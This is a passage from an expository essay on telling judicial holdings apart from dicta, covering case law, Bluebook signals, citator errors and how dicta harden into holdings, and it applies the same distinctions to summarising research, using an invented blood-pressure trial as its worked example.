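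Lord Atkin also extended *George v Skivington* (1869), in which a chemist sold a man a harmful hair wash, knowing that the man's wife would use it, and the court allowed her to sue. Lord Atkin called the case direct authority for Mrs Donoghue, although Stevenson, unlike the chemist, did not know who would use his product. Lord Buckmaster remarked that "few cases can have lived so dangerously and lived so long", and wanted to discard it.

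Three years later, in *Grant v Australian Knitting Mills*, the Privy Council had to decide how far *Donoghue* reached. Mr Grant had developed dermatitis from new underpants. The third statement would not have helped him, because it covered only food and drink. The Privy Council adopted Lord Atkin's closing proposition as the ratio of *Donoghue*, but limited it to defects hidden from the consumer, and Mr Grant won. According to the Supreme Court of Western Australia speech, Lord Wright, who gave the decision, later compared judges to ancient sailors "hugging the coast from point to point".

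Courts have accepted the neighbour principle less consistently. In the 1970s, the House of Lords made it the first step in a general test for duties of care in *Anns v Merton London Borough Council*. Lord Keith later called that decision "judicial legislation", and the House abandoned it in *Murphy v Brentwood District Council*. Courts have still recognised duties unrelated to products, as in *Spring v Guardian Assurance*, where an employee won a negligence claim over a careless job reference. But in *Sullivan v Moody* (2001), the High Court of Australia refused to let parents sue doctors and social workers for carelessly investigating allegations of child abuse, partly because the parents could then recover damages for harmful statements where defamation law would not allow them.

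A lawyer who in 1932 called the neighbour principle the holding of *Donoghue* would have been right about some later cases and wrong about others, and she could not have worked out which from the facts of *Donoghue*.

### No vehicles in the park

Michaels illustrates narrowing with a court deciding whether a car may enter a park. Unlike in Tyler's tricycle example, the court makes the rule itself. It keeps the car out and explains that "no vehicles are allowed in the park". Later, someone wants to enter in a wheelchair. Even if a wheelchair is undoubtedly a vehicle, the second court may well let it in by making an exception for mobility aids, because the reasons for excluding cars apply weakly to wheelchairs and their users have a special need for them.

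The first court's statement about vehicles covered the car and was the court's reason for excluding it, so as applied to cars it is a holding on almost any test. A remark that grills are forbidden too would have been an aside, because it had nothing to do with the car. But the second court has now treated the same statement about vehicles as not binding for wheelchairs. The statement has become a holding for cars and, in effect, a dictum for mobility aids, although nobody could have drawn that line from the first opinion alone.

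Abramowicz and Stearns would classify the case differently. They let a court state a broad rule that covers the facts, provided that it doesn't add a second rule for other facts. "No vehicles" is one broad rule, so all of it is a holding, including its application to wheelchairs. "No cars, and no wheelchairs either" is two rules, and the second is a dictum. Oddly, the broad rule would bind later courts on wheelchairs without mentioning them, while the express statement about wheelchairs would not.

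The US Supreme Court narrowed one of its own statements in much the same way in *Arkansas Game & Fish Commission v. United States* (2012). Army engineers had changed how they released water from a dam, and for several years the resulting floods damaged timber in a wildlife preserve. A trial court awarded the state commission that owned the land nearly $5.7 million under the constitutional rule that the government must pay for property it takes. The appeals court reversed the award because the floods had stopped. It relied on *Sanguinetti v. United States* (1924), in which the Supreme Court had said that flooding must be a "permanent" invasion of the land to count as a taking.

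The Supreme Court reversed again and warned against reading general statements in its opinions so rigidly. Michaels points out that a narrower rule, requiring the flooding to be foreseeable, would have been enough to decide *Sanguinetti*. But the Court gave the requirement of permanence as one of the reasons for its decision in that case, and the appeals court had followed it as written.

### A spectrum or a line

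Michaels concludes that sorting every statement into binding holdings and non-binding dicta is a mistake. He would keep asides as pure dicta but give any statement that leads to the judgment some binding force, which weakens as the statement becomes broader. He applies Marshall's point in *Cohens* by degrees, reasoning that the further a rule reaches beyond the facts, the less likely it is that the court investigated its consequences.

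He tests the idea on an imaginary case about Slobber, a Great Dane that ran through a family's picnic. The court forbids Slobber to play fetch in the park because a dog playing fetch is off its lead and because dogs are not allowed. A later court could admit a guide dog on a lead by departing only from the broadest statement, that dogs are not allowed. A small, calm dog off its lead is harder to admit because the court must also depart from the narrower rule against loose dogs. If another Great Dane arrives to play fetch, the court has almost no basis for distinguishing the case from Slobber's.

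In a footnote, Michaels expresses this as a formula:

*Power = Breadth × Weight*

If a statement's total power stays roughly constant, a rule that covers twice as many situations has half the weight in each. This formula is only an illustration, since there is no unit for measuring breadth, and Michaels concedes that treating breadth as objective is something of a fiction. Other considerations affect weight too. A proposed exception is weaker if the first court considered and rejected it, and a ruling may count for less if the court gave a second sufficient reason. On this view, the dead-address and auction rulings in Ms Dunn's case would each lose a little force, but neither would become a dictum.

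The main reply is that courts need a yes-or-no answer. A trial judge either has to apply a higher court's rule or is free not to. Some statutes also depend on the distinction between holding and dicta, as the 1996 Act did in Brenda Andrew's case. Dorf considered a spectrum and rejected it as too radical, because it might mean giving up the distinction altogether. The legal philosopher Larry Alexander thought it logically indefensible for a judge to accept a narrow rule as binding while ignoring the broader rule from which the earlier court had derived it.

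Michaels answers that even if a court's final choice is all or nothing, the weight it gives a statement need not be. A judge may give a rule some weight but decline to apply it because other considerations outweigh it. He accepts that lawyers would then argue about weight instead of labels, but thinks this would be a more honest argument. He also doesn't think a strict line makes the law more predictable, since broad statements from different cases can conflict.

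His account fits the wheelchair and the Arkansas floods better than a strict line does. It helps less when a judge must decide whether she may depart from a rule, because he doesn't say how much weight is enough. Someone describing a case has an easier task, since she can report the narrow ruling firmly and the broad statement more cautiously.

### Narrow and inclusive views of precedent

Some American courts treat the authority of dicta as a matter of degree. *The Scope of Precedent* (Kozel 2014) reports that one federal appeals court has said the Supreme Court's dicta bind it "almost as firmly" as holdings, and that others give them "considerable weight". Such phrases conflate two questions that Kozel separates. A precedent's scope determines whether it applies to a new dispute, and its strength determines how much a court must defer to it if it does.

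On the restrictive view of scope, a precedent is a specific legal rule applied to the facts before the court. Four Supreme Court justices took this view in *United States v. Alvarez* (2012), which concerned a law against lying about military honours. Earlier opinions had described false statements as valueless. The four justices said those opinions all concerned fraud, defamation or some other recognised legal harm, and they refused to apply the description to lies in general.

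On the inclusive view, a precedent also includes the court's broader reasoning and any detailed instructions it gave for future cases. In *Miranda v. Arizona* (1966), for example, the Court listed four warnings that American police must give suspects before questioning them. Ernesto Miranda had received none of them, so someone who held strictly to the restrictive view could argue that the Court had no power to decide what happens when the police give only three. Courts nevertheless treat the whole list as binding.

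Kozel argues that the words "holding" and "dictum" cannot settle how broadly to read an opinion. A judge who wants the Supreme Court to guide lower courts has reason to read its opinions broadly, because the Court hears few cases. But a judge who thinks the Constitution strictly limits judicial lawmaking has reason to read them narrowly. Kozel objects that courts move between these two views without explaining why.

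*Holdings, Dicta, and the Paradigms of Precedent* uses *United States v. Windsor* (2013) as its main example. The Supreme Court struck down a provision of the Defense of Marriage Act under which the federal government refused to recognise same-sex marriages, even those valid under state law. The Court was not asked to decide whether a state could refuse to allow such marriages. The majority confined its holding to marriages that states had made lawful, and Chief Justice Roberts, in dissent, stressed that "the logic of its opinion does not decide" whether states could refuse to allow them. Justice Scalia, also dissenting, predicted that only the Court's "sense of what it can get away with" would limit the holding.

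Challenges to state bans followed within months. In *Kitchen v. Herbert*, a challenge to Utah's ban, each side argued that *Windsor* required the judge to rule in its favour. Utah relied on passages about the states' traditional authority over marriage, and the couples on passages about equal liberty and dignity. The judge struck down the ban. Four federal appeals courts also ruled against state bans, but a fifth upheld those in its region.

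In *Obergefell v. Hodges* (2015), the Supreme Court ruled five to four that states must license same-sex marriages and recognise those performed in other states. The Court drew on *Windsor* but treated the question as one that *Windsor* had left open. Lawyers who had given *Windsor* a broad reading correctly predicted the outcome, but it would still be a breadth error to cite *Windsor* as the case that required states to allow same-sex marriage.

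### Stating a holding with its facts

A statement of a holding should carry the facts on which it depends, much as a report of a drug trial should say who took the drug and for how long. Here is *Donoghue* without them:

> The House of Lords held that people owe a duty of care to anyone they could foreseeably injure.

And with them:

The House of Lords held that, if the alleged facts were true, a manufacturer who sold a drink in a sealed, opaque bottle whose contents nobody could inspect before they reached the consumer owed the consumer a duty to take reasonable care that the drink was safe.

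The second version leaves out the snail, the café and the ice cream. A fact belongs in the statement if changing it would give a later judge who follows the original reasoning a reason to decide differently. Replacing the snail with a mouse would not give the judge such a reason. Replacing the bottle with a clear one that the shopkeeper could have checked might, because the majority relied on the lack of any chance to inspect.

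The longer version is narrower than the law soon became, since the Privy Council applied the duty to clothing in 1935. A writer who needs that point can add it in a second sentence and cite *Grant*.

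## How lawyers mark what a source supports, and how the marking fails

A legal brief may cite dozens of cases, and writing out each holding with its facts takes space, so American lawyers put much of this information into the citation itself. They follow *The Bluebook*, a manual taught in many law schools and used by courts and law reviews. The citation "*Estelle v. Gamble*, 429 U.S. 97, 104 (1976)" refers to volume 429 of the Supreme Court's official reports, where the case starts on page 97 and the relevant passage is on page 104. Lawyers can add a word before the case name to show how closely that passage supports their claim, and a note in parentheses at the end to show what kind of statement the passage is.

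### Signals

The word before the case name is called a signal, and leaving it out also has a meaning. Suppose a lawyer wants to establish that *a storage company does not give notice by posting a letter to a house it knows the customer has left*. Her best authority is Ms Dunn's case, where the ruling on the closed email address is on page 12 of the opinion. She could cite it in four ways:

- ***Dunn v. Larkfield Storage*, at 12.** With no signal, she is claiming that the court directly stated the proposition on page 12. That is false, because the court ruled on an email and said nothing about letters.
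- ***See Dunn*, at 12.** She is claiming that the proposition clearly follows from the ruling, although the reader must take a small step to reach it. This is arguable, since in both situations the company knows that its message will not arrive.
- ***Cf. Dunn*, at 12 (holding that an email to an address the company knew was closed was not notice).** She is claiming only that the court decided a similar point, and she describes it so that the reader can judge the similarity.
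- ***But see Dunn*, at 12.** She is conceding that the case points the other way. That would be right if the court had said, for example, that a company may always use the last address the customer supplied.

The third citation is the safest. In *Bluebook Signals Explained*, a Georgetown law school guide, Miller (2026) uses "cf." for a similar gap, citing a ruling that a broken arm is a serious medical need to support the claim that a broken leg is one too.

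Lawyers put "see" before a citation when the gap between the claim and the source is smaller. In *Estelle*, the Supreme Court held that prison officers violate the Constitution if they are deliberately indifferent to a prisoner's serious medical needs. A lawyer who cites *Estelle* for the claim that proper medical care for prisoners is important needs "see", because the Court did not say so explicitly. She also needs "see" if she cites it for the claim that her own client is entitled to treatment, because the Court did not discuss her client.

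Signals are useful only if writers and readers agree on what they mean, and for several years they did not. The sixteenth edition of *The Bluebook*, in 1996, told writers to omit the signal only when they had just quoted or named the source. Salmon's *Signal Confusion* (2017) explains that this left no way to distinguish a source that stated a point from one that merely implied it. In January 1997 the Association of American Law Schools condemned the change and encouraged law reviews to keep using the old rules, according to LLRX's *YIKES! The Bluebook's Generative AI Is Flawed* (2026). The seventeenth edition restored those rules. Salmon suspects that lawyers who put "see" before every citation learned the 1996 rule and never noticed its reversal. The University of Texas's Tarlton Law Library, in *Bluebook Legal Citation*, calls "see" probably the most used "(and abused)" signal.

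Signals protect better against breadth errors than against status errors. According to Salmon, "see" used to cover support from dicta as well as implied support. Miller's guide to the current rules defines the signals by how directly the source supports the claim, but a judge can state something directly in a dictum.

### Pinpoints and parentheticals

The last page number in the *Estelle* citation, 104, is the pinpoint. Miller requires one in every citation except those that begin with "see generally", which introduces background reading. Salmon ranks missing pinpoints as the most significant citation error students and lawyers make, ahead of wrong signals, and notes that nobody wants to read a 100-page case to find a statement in footnote four.

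A pinpoint citation lets the reader quickly check that the court wrote the words. She has to read more of the opinion to find out whether they are part of the holding, because that depends on what the court was deciding and how the passage contributed to its reasons.

The parenthetical can save her some of that work. A writer uses "(holding that ...)" to say that the court decided the point, and "(noting that ...)" to say only that the court mentioned it. Miller uses "noting" for a federal appeals court's remark that a crippling fear of needles may be a serious medical need, and "arguing" for a law review article's claim that *Estelle* does little for prisoners in practice. Two other parentheticals mark weaker authority. "(Dictum)" belongs after a citation to the judge's remark about text messages in Ms Dunn's case, and "(Thomas, J., dissenting)" after any quotation from Justice Thomas's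 opinion in *Andrew v. White*.

A lawyer may hesitate to write "(dictum)" because it weakens the authority she cites. LawProse's *Acknowledging dictum*, a lesson for legal writers, argues that the label makes her more credible, especially if she also explains what circumstances the court had in mind.

The 2025 edition of *The Bluebook* also permits "(citation modified)" after a quotation from which the writer has removed internal quotation marks, brackets or ellipses, as The Bluebook's *Twenty-Second Edition Information* explains. Removing them makes the quotation easier to read, but internal quotation marks often show that a court was repeating someone else's words. Without them, a reader has to open the opinion to find that out.

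### The syllabus is not the opinion

Every syllabus of a US Supreme Court decision carries a note saying that the syllabus is for the reader's convenience and is not part of the opinion. The note cites *United States v. Detroit Timber & Lumber Co.* (1906), in which one side had relied on the headnote of an earlier case, *Hawley v. Diller*. The Court answered that a headnote is the reporter's work and gives only his understanding of the decision, and that this one was a misinterpretation of the decision's scope.

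*Write The Cites Right*, a chapter on legal citation, tells lawyers to skim headnotes and syllabuses to save time but never to cite or quote them. Judges were once less strict, and New York's highest court quoted a headnote in *People v. O'Brien* in 1888. Even an official summary can change the breadth of a rule, as the syllabus in *Payne* showed. An AI summary deserves no more trust than a syllabus, and lawyers can reasonably use it the same way, to find the passage they will cite.

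### Citators

A lawyer who has described a case accurately still needs to know what later courts did with it. Databases called citators record this. The main American ones are Shepard's, on the research service Lexis, and KeyCite, on its rival Westlaw. Bloomberg Law has a third, BCite. Editors read later decisions and label how each one treated the earlier case.

Devins and Klein's *The Vanishing Common Law Judge?* describes the main labels citators use to show how later courts treated a case. Shepard's marks a case as "followed", with a green symbol, if the later court treated it as controlling. "Distinguishing" means that the facts differed or required a different application of the law. "Criticizing" means that the later court disagreed with the reasoning or result, even if it had no power to change the precedent. A red symbol marks the most serious treatment, such as overruling. KeyCite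 also gives one to four stars for how fully the later court discussed the case, from a brief mention to more than a printed page.

A citator's warning symbol can mislead because one opinion may contain several holdings. If a higher court rejected only the auction ruling in Ms Dunn's case, a citator might put a red symbol on the whole case, even though the dead-address ruling was still good law. A library guide from Vanderbilt University warns that the negative treatment may concern a different issue from the one a lawyer is researching, and that she must read the later cases to tell.

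The labels are often wrong. In 2018 the law librarian Paul Hellyer examined 357 pairs of cases in which at least one of the three citators (Shepard's, KeyCite and BCite) had reported that the later case treated the earlier one negatively. All three did so in only 53 pairs, or 15%, according to LLRX's *Is it a "Good" Case?* (2019), a review of the study. Some disagreements were false alarms, so Hellyer read the opinions and decided what each label should have been. Shepard's and KeyCite had missed or mislabelled about a third of the negative treatments, and BCite more than two-thirds.

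The editors had more trouble interpreting the later cases than finding them. Hellyer's sample included four cases that the US Supreme Court had overruled. Each citator described at least one of these overrulings as something milder, and one citator did so for three of them. Such mistakes led to further errors in the entries for other cases. Hellyer's figures show that trained editors with the full opinion in front of them often misjudge how one court treated another's decision. The figures do not give an error rate for citators in general, because he chose only pairs that at least one service had flagged and so could not count negative treatment that all three had missed.

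### How a dictum becomes a holding

Judges also misreport what earlier courts decided. Pierre Leval, a federal appeals judge in New York, complained in a 2005 lecture that courts regularly present dicta as holdings and that later courts accept them as binding. In the published version, *Judging Under the Constitution* (2006), he remarks that "the court held" often means no more than "the court wrote". A judge who wants to avoid an earlier statement may also make the opposite mistake and call it a dictum without giving a reason. A parenthetical that begins with "holding" is therefore only a claim about the cited case, and the reader may have to check it.

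Leval's test resembles Wambaugh's, except that Leval asks whether reversing a statement would change either the judgment or the reasoning behind it. Under his test, a second reason sufficient to support the judgment is therefore not automatically dictum, though he thinks courts may owe such reasons less deference.

As a trial judge, Leval spent years scrupulously following a procedure that he later recognised as dicta. It came from *United States v. Ronder* (1981), in which an appeals court set out detailed steps for trial judges who receive a note from the jury. Jon Newman, who wrote the opinion, later described much of it as dicta containing "gratuitous advice", but the opinion did not label it as advice, and Leval thought he had to follow it. When other trial judges departed from the procedure, the appeals court said they had erred. Leval admired the procedure but thought the court should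 have presented it as a recommendation, partly because trial judges might then have thought about how to improve it.

Leval adds two reasons to Marshall's for distrusting dicta. He says that nobody can appeal against a remark, and that the other judges on a panel check a colleague's draft mainly for the result and the reasons behind it. Hall, Macher and Khun (2017), in *Holding versus Dicta*, found some statistical support for the second point in the separate opinions that US Supreme Court justices write when they agree with a result. The pattern fitted their theory that the ideologically middle justice in the majority controls the holding while the opinion's author controls the dicta. If they are right, a dictum in a majority opinion may represent only one justice's views.

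Dicta also gain authority as later courts repeat them. Stinson (2010), in *Why Dicta Becomes Holding and Why it Matters*, blames habits such as emulating the Supreme Court and paying too much attention to words, phrases and quotations. Stinson also blames electronic keyword searches, which let a lawyer find a phrase without understanding the case it comes from.

The remark about text messages in Ms Dunn's case could become a "holding" in three steps. A second court, deciding a dispute about late rent, quotes as background the judge's statement that a text message "would probably have been enough". A third court cites both cases to show that a text message is sufficient notice, and omits "probably". A lawyer who searches for "text message" and "notice" then finds two apparent authorities and writes "holding that" before each. None of the three cases involved a text message. Each writer made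 only a small change, and someone who checked the last citation against the third court's opinion would find the words there.

### How often judges use the distinction

Klein and Devins (2013), in *Dicta, Schmicta*, tried to measure how much the distinction between holdings and dicta matters in practice. They searched about 700,000 American cases that Westlaw reported for 2008 to 2010 and found nearly 14,000 that mentioned it. In only about 220 cases, fewer than one in every 3,000 searched, had a lower court refused to follow a higher court's statement because it was a dictum. The rate was about one in 2,000 in federal trial courts, and one in 4,000 in both federal appeals courts and state courts. By contrast, lawyers referred to dicta 8,406 times in federal appeals briefs alone over the same period.

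Most of the 700,000 cases probably gave the judge no reason to consider a higher court's dictum, so the rate per case understates how often judges refuse to follow one when they have the opportunity. Judges can also avoid an inconvenient dictum by not mentioning it. Even among the cases that mentioned the distinction, only about one in 60 contained a refusal.

*Much Ado About Dictum* (Blackman, 2013) describes a smaller survey, from a paper Blackman wrote as a law student in 2008, in about a week by his own account. He read over four hundred cases that distinguish holding from dictum to find out what courts think dicta are worth, whose dicta they must follow and how they define the term. The answers varied so much that he called the distinction a "standardless standard" that lets judges evade precedent, or create it, without having to justify themselves. The two surveys' findings seem to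 conflict but are compatible, because judges may rarely refuse to follow a dictum and still apply no consistent test when they do. Blackman also chose cases in which judges discussed the distinction, and these are likely to include the hardest ones.

In a second study, Devins and Klein looked at how federal trial judges treated precedents in general. They sampled 200 cases from every tenth year between 1932 and 2012 and used Shepard's labels to count how often judges followed a higher court's decision and how often they resisted it, usually by distinguishing it. In 1932, judges resisted 44% of the precedents from their own appeals court that they discussed in substance, but by 2012 they resisted 6%. For Supreme Court precedents, the share fell from 60% to 8%.

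The early percentages are rough, since the 1932 figure for appeals courts rests on only 18 precedents. Hellyer's results also show that the labels contain many errors, but random errors would not produce such a steady fall. The trend remained when Devins and Klein controlled for the age of the precedent, the type of case and the judges' political differences. They suggest that electronic research, heavier caseloads and greater reliance on law clerks all contributed.

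### Following dicta as prediction

A lower court may have good reasons to follow a higher court's dicta. Kozel observes that Supreme Court justices themselves commonly defer to their predecessors' broad statements, so a lower court that does the same will often reach the result the Supreme Court would have reached. The parties avoid the cost of an appeal, and people can plan around the likely rule before anyone litigates it. The Wisconsin Supreme Court went further in 2010. The State Bar of Wisconsin reports that the court barred lower courts from dismissing statements in its published opinions as dicta, because that would amount to withdrawing them.

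Some dicta predict the law much better than others. *Dicta Redefined* (McAllister, 2011) contrasts two examples. In *Florida v. J.L.* (2000), the Supreme Court ruled that an anonymous phone tip was not enough to justify stopping and frisking someone for a gun, but suggested that a graver danger might change the answer. Lower courts consistently turned the suggestion into law. In *Giles v. California* (2008), the Court made a similar closing remark about domestic abuse cases, and lower courts interpreted it very differently from one another. McAllister suggests looking at how many judges endorsed a dictum, how fully they discussed it, how close it was to the facts, whether it clarified a line in existing law and whether the court stood by it later.

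When lower courts treat every broad statement as settled, they also deprive higher courts of criticism. Devins and Klein give the example of a 1967 Supreme Court ruling that restricted how manufacturers could control the resale of their goods. Over the next nine years, lower courts distinguished it 35 times and followed it 23 times. The Supreme Court referred to this resistance when it reconsidered the rule in 1977, although nobody can know whether it would have reconsidered the rule anyway.

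The argument from prediction justifies following a dictum but not calling it a holding. In *Myers v. Loudoun County Public Schools* (2005), a federal appeals court upheld the recitation of the Pledge of Allegiance, with its reference to God, in state schools. The Supreme Court had avoided the question a year earlier, and the appeals judges relied heavily on its dicta. One of them, Diana Motz, wrote that without those dicta the case could have been extremely close. Leval thought the judges had failed in their duty to decide the question for themselves. But they said they were relying on dicta, so a lawyer could see how much support the Supreme Court's past decisions gave their ruling.

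Newman worried that trial judges might ignore his advice in *Ronder* if he called it dicta. Leval replied that they would follow a higher court's recommendation anyway. Klein and Devins's study found that lower courts rarely refused to follow dicta, which suggests that Leval was right. Higher courts would probably lose little influence by labeling their dicta accurately.

### A human baseline for AI

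An AI system that calls a dictum a holding makes a mistake that experienced judges also make, but nobody in this literature has measured how often lawyers make it. Klein and Devins counted refusals to follow dicta, which doesn't measure this mistake because a judge can describe a dictum correctly and still follow it. Leval's evidence is his own experience. Hellyer's error rates are the closest measure, but they concern how later cases treated a decision rather than what the decision held.

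In a fair comparison, practising lawyers and AI systems would read the same opinions and passages and say what the court decided, and experts would grade the answers without knowing who wrote them. The experts should check the answers against the opinions themselves. If they took later judges' "(holding that ...)" parentheticals as correct, they would reward an AI system for repeating the judges' mistakes.

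They should also allow for real disagreement. Hellyer set aside cases where reasonable experts might differ and often accepted more than one label for the rest. In *Validate Your Authority* (2026), Demir and Canbaz reused his annotations to test language models and found more than one acceptable label in 46 of the 239 pairs they kept. A system should not lose marks for choosing either side of a dispute like the one over *Payne*, as long as it reports the dispute.

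Average human performance is a useful comparison for AI summaries, but the target should be the written convention of giving a signal that matches the support, a pinpoint citation to the passage and a parenthetical identifying the kind of statement. A storage company that relies on a false "holding" about text messages loses its case whether a judge, an editor or a language model made the mistake. Even a system that did as well as Shepard's or KeyCite in Hellyer's sample would get about one negative treatment in three wrong, so a lawyer would still have to read the cases. Courts already expect this of anyone who files a brief drafted with AI.

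## What carries over from court opinions to other sources

Most documents that people ask an AI system to summarise are not court opinions, and their authors do not mark asides as dicta. But in a clinical trial or a public inquiry, as in a court case, someone sets out to answer a question, examines material to answer it, and then writes a document that contains more than the answer. A reader can therefore ask many of the questions about that document that a lawyer asks about a case.

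### Seven questions for any source

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Precedent and Analogy in Legal Reasoning* lists the parts of a judgment, such as the issue and the ruling. The first four questions below adapt those parts to other sources, and the last three guard against common misreadings of a case.

1. *What question did the source set out to answer?* In a judgment this is the issue, and in a trial it is the objective, which the researchers should have written down before they began.
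2. *What did its authors examine?* Judges examine the evidence and arguments in one dispute. Researchers examine the people they enrolled and the outcomes they measured.
3. *What did they conclude?* This is the ruling or the main result.
4. *Which statements depend on that examination?* A sentence that the authors could just as well have written before they started is background or opinion.
5. *Who is speaking?* It may be the author, a critic or someone with an interest in the matter. The Westlaw tool that misread *Bragg v. Linden Research* credited the court with a company's announcement.
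6. *Under what conditions does the conclusion hold?* A holding depends on certain facts, and a trial result on who took part, what they received and for how long.
7. *Has anyone corrected it since?* A higher court may have overruled the case, or a journal may have retracted the paper.

Medical journals already ask authors for most of this information. *CONSORT 2025 statement* (Hopewell, Chan and colleagues, 2025) gives a 30-item checklist for reports of randomised trials, which assign treatments by chance. The items include the trial's objectives, its eligibility rules, the outcomes planned in advance and an interpretation consistent with the results. *Preparing a Manuscript for Submission to a Medical Journal*, from the International Committee of Medical Journal Editors (ICMJE), makes authors responsible for checking that each reference supports the statement attached to it and that they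 have not relied on a retracted article.

The questions also apply outside medicine. Suppose an inquiry into a footbridge collapse finds that the bolts had corroded, and its report quotes a retired engineer who believes other bridges of the same design are unsafe. The headline "Inquiry finds bridges unsafe" fails the second question, because the inquiry inspected only one bridge, and the fifth, because the opinion was the engineer's.

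### An invented trial

The following trial is invented. Researchers enrol 412 adults aged 50 to 70 whose systolic blood pressure (the higher number in a reading) is mildly raised. They assign 206 of them at random to a new tablet and 206 to a dummy tablet. After twelve weeks they measure everyone's systolic pressure in millimetres of mercury (mmHg), and they measure no other outcome. Their paper includes these sentences:

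| Sentence in the paper | What kind of statement it is |
|---|---|
| "High blood pressure raises the risk of heart attacks." | Background from earlier research |
| "Systolic pressure fell by 11 mmHg with the tablet and 4 mmHg with the dummy, a difference of 7 mmHg (95% confidence interval 4 to 10)." | The main result, with a range showing how precise it is |
| "The tablet lowered systolic pressure over twelve weeks in these patients." | The conclusion, which depends on the main result |
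| "The manufacturer describes the tablet as well tolerated." | A claim by an interested party about something the trial did not measure |
| "In an analysis we had not planned, pressure fell further in women than in men." | An exploratory result |
| "We excluded people with kidney disease, who may respond differently." | A condition on the conclusion, followed by a guess |
| "By lowering blood pressure, the tablet may also prevent heart attacks." | Speculation |

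The sentence about women is the hardest to classify. It depends on the trial's data, but the researchers did not design the trial to compare women with men. Researchers who compare enough groups will often find a difference somewhere by chance. *Differential Treatment Effects of Subgroup Analyses in Phase 3 Oncology Trials* (Sherry, Hahn and colleagues, 2024) examined 379 cancer trials that reported such comparisons, with a median of nine per trial. If a treatment works equally well for everyone and each comparison has a 5% chance of showing a difference anyway, nine independent comparisons will show at least one false difference 37% of the time (1 − 0.95⁹). Only one of the 379 trials corrected for the number of comparisons it made.

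The trial reports contained 101 claims that a treatment worked differently in some group of patients. Using a standard rating scale, Sherry and colleagues judged none of these claims highly credible, seven moderately credible and the other 94 of low or very low credibility. Even so, 39 of the claims appeared in the conclusions of the articles. A low rating does not make a claim false, but some claims have failed when researchers tested them. The ARTIST trial, for example, found no overall difference between two treatments given after stomach cancer surgery, but suggested a possible benefit for patients whose cancer had reached the lymph nodes. A second trial, ARTIST 2, studied such patients and found no difference. By contrast, the court in *R v Gotts* adopted the remark about attempted murder from *R v Howe*.

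A faithful summary of the invented trial might read:

> In a twelve-week trial of 412 adults aged 50 to 70 with mildly raised blood pressure, a new tablet lowered systolic pressure by about 7 mmHg more than a placebo did. The researchers suggested that the tablet might also prevent heart attacks, but they did not measure this.

This version contains a status error:

> In a twelve-week trial of 412 adults aged 50 to 70 with mildly raised blood pressure, a new tablet lowered systolic pressure and prevented heart attacks.

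And this one contains a breadth error:

> A trial has shown that a new tablet lowers blood pressure in older adults.

The status error is easy to miss because every detail about the participants is correct. The version with the breadth error does not mention heart attacks, but it covers 85-year-olds, people with dangerously high pressure and people who take the tablet for years. A doctor may have good reason to expect the tablet to work for a 71-year-old patient, but that reason comes from her knowledge of medicine, and a summary should not credit it to the trial.

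### Authority and evidence

A court's ruling and a clinical trial's result have different kinds of authority. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy distinguishes theoretical from practical authority. A court's decision has theoretical authority if the way the court reached it gives people good reason to believe it is correct. It has practical authority if it helps make the law, so that later courts must follow it even if they believe it is wrong. Common-law precedents have practical authority, but a clinical trial can have only theoretical authority. Readers believe its result because of its design and data, and may stop believing it when better data arrive.

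The difference is clearest when a precedent looks mistaken. In the U.S. Supreme Court's *Kimble v. Marvel Entertainment, LLC* (2015), Stephen Kimble had sold Marvel his patent on a toy that shoots foam string like Spider-Man's webs. The price included 3% of future sales, with no end date. Neither side then knew about *Brulotte v. Thys Co.* (1964), which bars patent holders from collecting royalties on sales made after the patent expires. Marvel later discovered the case and asked a court to confirm that it could stop paying when the patent expired in 2010. The appeals court agreed, but called the *Brulotte* rule "counterintuitive" and its rationale "arguably unconvincing".

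Kimble asked the Supreme Court to overrule *Brulotte*, arguing that it rested on a mistaken belief that such royalties always harm competition. The Court refused by six votes to three. The majority saw no error in his economics, but it did not think *Brulotte* depended on that belief, and it said that Congress could change the rule. It explained that following precedent "means sticking to some wrong decisions", and that even a good argument that the Court had made a mistake would not be enough to overrule one. Scientists have no such duty to follow a study whose reasoning they find unconvincing.

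French courts officially treat earlier decisions more the way scientists treat studies. Lawyers regularly cite past cases, but judges justify their rulings by the legal code and do not mention those cases.

A summary of research therefore has to include how strong the support is, which a summary of a holding can leave out. *Donoghue v. Stevenson* was decided by three votes to two, and it bound lower courts as firmly as a unanimous decision would have. But a trial with 412 participants generally provides better evidence than a similar one with 40, and several good trials provide better evidence than one. A reader who sees "the court held that a manufacturer owes this duty" learns what the law was after the decision, while a reader who sees "the trial found that the tablet lowers blood pressure" learns only that there is some reason to believe it does.

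It also follows that a holding can be wrong and a dictum right. If larger trials of similar drugs have found fewer heart attacks, the closing remark about the new tablet may well be true. Calling it speculation means only that this trial provides no evidence for it. A writer who wants to make the claim can cite the larger trials.

Wambaugh's test, in which a reader reverses a proposition and checks whether the decision could still stand, does not carry over directly either. The researchers could not have drawn their conclusion about the tablet if they had believed the blood pressure monitors were faulty, so under the test "the monitors worked properly" would be part of the holding. But the researchers only assumed this, so a summary that presented it as a finding would contain a status error.

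A better test for research is whether the results would probably have been different if the statement were false. A difference of 7 mmHg would have been very unlikely if the tablet had no effect on blood pressure, but the blood pressure readings could have been the same if the tablet had no effect on heart attacks. The answer is a matter of degree, because data may support a claim strongly or weakly.

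If a court gives two reasons that are each sufficient for its judgment, both are dicta under the strict necessity test. In research, by contrast, a second independent measurement that agrees with the first makes a finding more credible.

Some decisions within a clinical trial are closer to a court's. Many trials have a data and safety monitoring board, a committee that watches the results as they come in and may recommend stopping early. Stanev (2015), in *Data and Safety Monitoring Board and the Ratio Decidendi of the Trial*, compares these boards with courts and notes that, unlike courts, they make decisions essentially in secret. A board could follow an earlier board's reasons for stopping a trial much as a judge follows a precedent, but those reasons would not show that the treatment works.

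### Why tested statements deserve more trust

American courts distrust dicta for two reasons, accuracy and legitimacy, and only the first applies to research, since scientists don't exceed their powers by speculating. Marshall observed that judges investigate the question before them more carefully than other questions, and the same is true of researchers.

Leval says courts take more care with a rule that decides a case because they must accept its consequence, that one side wins and the other loses. A rule announced in a dictum has no such consequence, and he thinks judges are much more likely to get it wrong. He compares such a rule to a restaurant whose location guarantees customers however bad the food is. To make their claim about blood pressure, the researchers in the invented trial had to recruit 412 people and risk finding that the tablet did not work. They took no such risk in mentioning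 heart attacks, because no result of their trial could have contradicted them.

Other things being equal, this is a reason to trust one statement in a document more than another, but it does not make every aside doubtful. The paper's opening sentence, that high blood pressure raises the risk of heart attacks, is better established than anything the trial found, though the evidence for it comes from other studies. ICMJE tells authors to cite original research where possible, partly because review articles do not always reflect it accurately. A reader who wants to rely on a background statement should likewise trace it to the research that tested it.

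### A ratio is not a passage

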